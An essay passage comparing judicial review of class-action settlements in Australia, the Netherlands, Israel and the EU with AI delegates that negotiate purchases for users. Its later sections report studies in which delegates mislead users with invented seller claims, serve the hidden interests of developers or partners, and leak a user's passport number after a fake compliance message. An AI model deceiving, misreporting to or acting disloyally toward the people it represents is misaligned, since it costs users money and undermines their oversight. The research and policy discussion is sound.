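Under section 33V of Australia's Federal Court of Australia Act, a class action cannot be settled without a judge's approval, and the state of Victoria has a matching provision. In a shareholder case, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2025) asked whether the deal was fair between the two sides and also among the group members. Judges can appoint a "contradictor", a lawyer whose job is to argue against the settlement or the payments to lawyers and funders. This role resembles the devil's advocate that Rubenstein proposed for American courts.

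The best-known example followed the collapse of Banksia Securities, a finance company that had borrowed from the public by selling debentures, a kind of loan certificate. A class action for the lenders, led by a man named Bolitho, produced a A$64 million settlement in December 2017. The funder wanted A$5.2 million for legal costs and A$14.1 million in commission, according to Litigation Finance Insider. Together these came to 30 percent of the fund, a share that would not be unusual in an American court, and the trial judge approved it.

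Botsman, one of the debenture holders, appealed, and in November 2018 the Victorian Court of Appeal overturned the payments to the funder. CommBar Matters' *Banksia* (2018), a barristers' commentary on the ruling, notes that a judge can approve a settlement while refusing the payment the funder seeks from it. This lets the class keep its settlement while the court reviews the funder's payment.

The case went back to the trial court, and in March 2019 a court-appointed contradictor accused the funder and lawyers of serious breaches of duty. In October 2021 Justice John Dixon found that the funder and five lawyers had taken part in a fraudulent scheme to claim more than $19 million. The Victorian Reports' *Bolitho v Banksia Securities Limited (No 18)* (2023) records that the class's official solicitor had acted as little more than a "post-box" and that the court found evidence that documents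 had been deliberately destroyed. Dixon struck two barristers from the roll of lawyers, according to Hearsay. He also ordered $11.7 million in compensation, which would eventually go to the debenture holders, according to the Shepparton News.

A judge working alone from the lawyers' filings would have been unlikely to find this. The contradictor had the time and the duty to question the bills. But the court already had reason for suspicion by then, and only because one lender, Botsman, had appealed. Botsman came forward by chance, as Isaacson did in the *New York Times* case, and the system could not count on that happening.

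Appointing a contradictor does not guarantee protection either. After the Banksia revelations, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia worried that he too might have been misled when he approved the costs of a settlement involving the dairy company Murray Goulburn, even though that case had a contradictor. On his own initiative, he wrote to everyone involved to ask whether they wanted to reopen the question. Australian judges can also reject a settlement without a contradictor's help. In another case, the Federal Court did so after finding conflicts of interest and large gaps in the lawyers' preparation, which they had not explained to class members.

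### Cutting a fee that came too quickly

Victoria also lets a judge set the lawyers' percentage near the start of a case and revise it at the end. In a class action against the truck maker Hino, a judge set a rate in December 2023 that would have given the law firm Maurice Blackburn 24.66 percent of the $87 million settlement. The case settled sooner than expected, in early 2025, and Justice Jim Delany cut the rate to 17.932 percent. Three judges later upheld the cut (Neilson, 2026, *Plaintiff firm loses bid to recover millions in class action fees*).

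- 24.66% × $87 million = $21.45 million
- 17.932% × $87 million = $15.60 million

The difference, about $5.85 million, goes to group members. Delany's reason was that the original percentage would have given the firm a higher internal rate of return than it had earned in three-quarters of its past cases. The internal rate of return is a yearly rate of profit that rises when the money comes back sooner.

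This weakens the incentive to settle early for a low sum, because a judge who looks at the rate of return reduces the reward for speed. But it may also reduce what lawyers gain from settling a strong case quickly on good terms, and leave them unable to rely on the rate they were promised. Maurice Blackburn's *CALA Jul 2026 Report* (2026) says that courts have kept the original rate in the vast majority of such cases. The firm has an interest in presenting the system as stable, but if it is right, Hino is an exception.

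### The Netherlands, Israel and the European Union

Under the Dutch collective settlement act of 2005, a foundation or association that represents the injured people can negotiate a settlement with the company without filing a lawsuit. The two jointly ask the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to declare the agreement binding. Everyone it covers then has a limited time to opt out.

The court can still refuse to make a settlement binding. It did so with the first settlement for shareholders of the failed bank Fortis, partly because people who had signed up with a claimants' organization would have received more than others with the same losses. The refusal protected the shareholders who had not signed up and had no one representing them in the negotiations. The court later approved a revised settlement.

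Under Israel's class actions law, a judge should obtain an opinion from an outside examiner with relevant expertise before approving a settlement, unless there are special reasons not to. The examiner reports on the deal and does not have to oppose it. That suits questions such as whether the benefits in *Pella* were worth $90 million or $8.5 million, where the judge needed an independent accountant more than another advocate. How much this protects absent class members depends on how often judges use the exception and how often an examiner's report changes the terms.

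Under the European Union's 2020 directive on representative actions, approved organizations such as consumer associations bring cases on consumers' behalf. Article 11 requires the court to check whether a settlement breaks mandatory rules of national law or contains unenforceable terms, with particular attention to the consumers' interests. Member states may also let courts refuse a settlement because it is unfair, and may let individual consumers choose whether to be bound. The directive's minimum is weaker on paper than the American test, which always requires a finding of fairness.

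### Who opposes, and who pays

| System | Who can argue against the deal | Who pays them | How people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Class members who object | Themselves, unless they improve the deal | Opt-out in cases about money |
| United Kingdom | Class members, and others the tribunal admits, such as funders | Themselves | Opt-out or opt-in; people living abroad must opt in |
| Australia | Class members and court-appointed contradictors | Usually the settlement fund, for contradictors | Opt-out |
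| Netherlands | People the settlement covers, and rival organizations | Themselves | Opt-out |
| Israel | Class members and officials, with an examiner to advise the judge | The parties, for examiners | Mostly opt-out |
| EU directive | Left to national law | Left to national law | Each country chooses, but consumers from other member states must opt in |

Opponents who pay their own legal costs will intervene only when they have a lot of money at stake, and then they want that money. Innsworth tested the size of the Mastercard settlement thoroughly, but would have left class members with very little. The tribunal also ordered Innsworth to pay part of the costs its intervention caused Merricks, a risk that would deter most consumer groups.

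A contradictor has no such stake, and the cost is small in a large case. If one charged $100,000 in the bank example, that would be 10 cents for each of the million customers, and it would pay for itself by raising the $8 million left for them by 1.25 percent. In a $500,000 settlement, the same bill would equal a fifth of the total, so a judge might do better to use the British method and require a confidential opinion.

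Opt-in systems avoid the problem of absent class members by binding only people who have agreed. But if 2 percent of the bank's customers signed up, their claims would total $800,000 instead of $40 million, which may be too little for any lawyer to take the case. The other 980,000 customers would each keep a $40 claim they would never use, and the bank would keep almost all the money. For small claims, opting in protects people's legal rights but leaves those rights nearly worthless. Opting in makes more sense for investors or companies with large losses, who can be found and have a reason to respond.

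This evidence doesn't prove that absent class members do better in any other country than in America. The British tribunal had only five earlier approvals to draw on in its January 2026 judgment, three of them in the same car-shipping case, and all British cases concern competition law. The half-percent response in Gutmann's case is hard to compare with the 4 percent average in the FTC's American data, because the British passengers were asked about train journeys from at least seven years earlier, in the first settlement of its kind to reach distribution. Banksia shows that a contradictor can help uncover a fraud, but not how many frauds go unnoticed elsewhere.

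Comparing Australian settlements with and without contradictors would also not show whether contradictors help class members, because judges presumably appoint them in the cases that already look suspicious. A court could get a much better answer by appointing contradictors at random in half of its larger settlements for a few years, then comparing the fees and the money that reached class members.

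## AI systems that bargain for many people

Judges review class settlements because a few lawyers bargain for many people who take no part. Companies are starting to create a similar arrangement outside the courts by selling AI systems that negotiate and buy things for their users. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) calls such a system a delegate, meaning one that a person entrusts with their preferences and authorizes to take actions that matter to them. Existing delegates handle customer-service requests, arrange meetings, buy goods and book reservations.

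One company's model can act for a huge number of people, so a quirk in the model affects all of them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that when different models shopped from the same range of products, the products' market shares differed greatly from model to model. People delegate to save time, so most won't check every purchase. Someone else may have to judge whether they would have agreed to the results.

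### Legal duties for delegates

Legal writers usually call these systems AI agents and start from the law on people who act for others. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines that law with the economic model of agents and principals that scholars also apply to class counsel. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without specifying which products to sell or which sales methods are acceptable. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that computer science and the law both recognize this problem of incomplete instructions. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, act only for the client and report anything the client would want to know.

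Courts can't simply apply those duties to software because, under the prevailing legal view, a program is a tool of the person using it. Kolt also observes that delegates do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents. The for-profit companies that build them have their own interests.

Suppose an AI delegate buys a user an item for $450 when another seller offers it for $425, because the delegate's company has a deal with the first seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Over a million such purchases, users would lose $25 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $25.

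Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims a delegate may also serve. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, but that lawmakers should adapt it rather than abandon it. *AI Agents are not ready* casts more doubt on the agency-law analogy, because several parties control a delegate at once and each can build in preferences that differ from the user's.

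A simpler approach is to put the duty on the company. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes that the model's developer and the business that offers it to users should both owe users a duty of loyalty, especially where the stakes are high. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that whether such a duty exists depends on how the company markets and designs the system and how far users rely on it. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Loyal Agent Evals* that companies' consumer terms generally do not make them fiduciaries, who are legally bound to put a client's interests first.

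Putting the duty on companies seems the better approach. Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties designed for human agents would work on a program, but a company can lose money and can change the model for every user at once.

### Predicting what a particular person would choose

If a model could reliably predict users' answers, nobody would need to ask them. Researchers test this with "digital twins", models that are given a real person's earlier answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions.

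*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that built AI twins of people from long interviews and surveys. On a standard social survey, the twins predicted people's answers 86 percent as accurately as those people reproduced them two weeks later. A model that knew only each person's demographic details reached 74 percent. On economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the twins reached 66 percent.

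Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave 1,784 people new questions in 19 studies and compared the answers with those of twins that had each received the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| What the model knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 |
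| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy, though they helped the model somewhat in telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for the demographic version.

High accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose 80 percent of a company's users would accept a certain deal. A program that predicts "accept" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time and wrong about every person who would refuse. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a similar problem in four datasets, where the average of other people's answers to a question predicted a person's answer better than the model did. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The model captured about a tenth of the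 lasting, question-specific differences between people, such as liking jazz but not cilantro. A person's own earlier answer captured 58 percent. Richer descriptions of the person and extra training on human answers left most of the gap in place.

Newer systems predict people's answers more accurately. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57 to 62 percent in one round of a survey by selecting which earlier answers the model should use for each question. In November, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested a model called Chiron on 4,767 cases, and it predicted people's withheld answers and choices more accurately than the other models. The gains extended to people and kinds of behavior not in its training data. This is real progress, but the share of answers predicted correctly doesn't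 show whether a model knows the person or only the typical answer.

A deal that covers everyone on the same terms may require only the average answer, not a prediction for each person. Peng and colleagues calculate that their digital twins estimated an average about as accurately as a survey of ten people would. Surveying a few hundred users is cheap and would be much more accurate. In Ahn and colleagues' study, the method that beat the models also relied on other people's answers to the actual question.

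Users' instructions are also an imperfect guide. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI given the 13 choices matched 74 percent of the person's later decisions, and one given the instructions matched 71 percent. Random guessing would match half. An AI given just two past choices did as well as one given the instructions. When people picked which of the two AIs would act for them, they chose the better one no more often than chance. A provider that lets users choose a delegate therefore can't assume they have chosen well.

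### How delegates treat the people they act for

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures how much of the available gain a delegate wins for its user. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. A price of $60 scores 1 for the buyer's delegate, and a price of $100 scores 0. The four models tested nearly always closed the deal but scored at or near zero as buyers, so in this example their users would have paid close to $100. Instructions to push for the user raised the score of one model, GPT-5.4, by 0.12, which would be worth $4.80 here.

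The researchers also scored whether each delegate had bargained competently, since a careless one can still get a good price by luck. GPT-4.1 did badly on both measures in 95 percent of the purchases. The other three models mostly bargained diligently but still got poor prices. Newer models may bargain better. A provider that counted only completed purchases would have reported almost perfect results for all four models tested.

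Delegates can also waste value that neither side needed to give up. In 160 negotiations between AI systems, *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that 96 percent ended in agreement, but the average deal lost a fifth of the value available to the two sides together. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 77 percent of the deals did not include it.

AI negotiators do worse when the other side applies pressure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained with institutions on behalf of individuals. Their rate of succeeding while staying faithful to the user fell by 7 points when the institution made very low offers and by 9 when it stonewalled. In one test, a fake compliance message led a model to disclose its user's passport number and home address.

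*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it helps when the user takes part in a negotiation. The researchers ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In some, the AI delegate had only a written description of what the user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, who had to agree to the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the two delegates.

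| The user's part | Change in the user's payout | Delegate misled or pressured the user |
|---|---|---|
| Written description only | Baseline | Not possible |
| Always replies passively ("I'll leave it to you") | −0.3% | 8.6% of games |
| Gives guidance at the start, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

One delegate pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. This behavior did not lead to better deals, and its rate ranged from 1.6 percent to 50 percent across models. An AI model did the scoring. Another played the users, and real people might catch more or fewer of the false reports. Still, the results suggest that asking for users' consent protects them less when the delegate is their only source of information.

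The best evidence from real people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them, then buy and sell their belongings without further approval. The models made 186 deals, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by a weaker model.

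For the same item, the stronger model sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than the weaker one, with an average price of about $20. The participants didn't notice. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred those with the weaker. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The participants were a small group of volunteers from an AI company, but 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, so users can be happy with a delegate that is costing them money.

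### Compared with a class settlement

Microsoft Research compares delegates to attorneys, real-estate agents and financial advisers, and Kolt gives the lawyer and client as an example of an agency relationship. The comparison below between delegates and class counsel is inferred from evidence about each and does not come from either source.

| | Class settlement | AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the representative | The settlement fund or the defendant, in an amount the judge sets | The user, and possibly sellers or advertisers |
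| Who sees the alternatives | The lawyers who negotiated | The delegate, and the provider if it keeps logs |
| Who argues against the deal | Objectors, if there are any, or a contradictor in some Australian cases | Usually nobody, unless the user checks |
| What silence means | The member is bound and gives up the claim | The deal may go ahead if the user has allowed it |
| Who measures the results | Sometimes the judge, through claims reports | The provider, if it chooses to |

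Class counsel and the company behind an AI bargaining system may both earn money from the other side. A judge sees class counsel's fee request, but a user may not know that the AI provider receives a commission from a seller, so disclosing it would be a sensible minimum.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that people got a good deal, both in class actions and in bargaining by AI systems. Class members often have too little at stake to respond. The people in Anthropic's experiment did respond, but they couldn't tell that another model would have got them a better price.

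If one company's model bargains for both buyers and sellers, there may also be a conflict like the one in the payment card case, where the same lawyers represented two groups of merchants. Any tendency that favors sellers would hurt all the buyers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that each of 13 models captured more value as a seller than as a buyer. The test's design may explain part of the difference, but a provider serving both sides would need to check whether its model favors one.

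Kolt raises the possibility of presuming that a delegate is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user, much as the Ninth Circuit treats a settlement as invalid until the judge finds otherwise. This presumption would be excessive for a $5 purchase, and a delegate that misreports negotiations could also misreport its reasons. It makes more sense to put the burden on the provider, which would have to produce records of the offers its delegates received.

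### Where the comparison fails

A court can't practically ask a million bank customers whether they accept a settlement, but an AI provider can ask a user with one message. The user can set a spending limit or require approval above it. Asking too often would defeat the purpose of delegating, so it makes sense to ask about large or unusual deals and to show the alternatives.

Users can also drop an AI delegate and shop as they did before, whereas a class member who opts out of a small settlement is left with a claim that no lawyer will take. Users' ability to leave gives providers a reason to serve them well, but only in ways users notice, so it would do little about a hidden $25 markup.

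Most deals that AI delegates make are for individual users, so there is usually no common fund to divide and no release that ends everybody's claims. One user's bad purchase doesn't bind another, so outside review of every deal would be hard to justify. Review is most needed when a provider negotiates one set of terms for all its users, such as a group discount or a settlement of their complaints, because that would be much closer to a class action.

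The biggest difference is that an AI provider may hold every message and every rejected offer, while a judge has to reconstruct a negotiation from what the lawyers choose to file. Suppose an AI delegate sends 2 percent of purchases to a partner that charges $25 extra. Someone who makes 20 purchases a year would be overcharged less than once a year on average and would probably never recognize the problem. A random sample of 1,000 purchases would contain about 20 cases. An auditor with access to the logs could find the pattern in an afternoon, but the company that holds them may be earning a commission from the partner.
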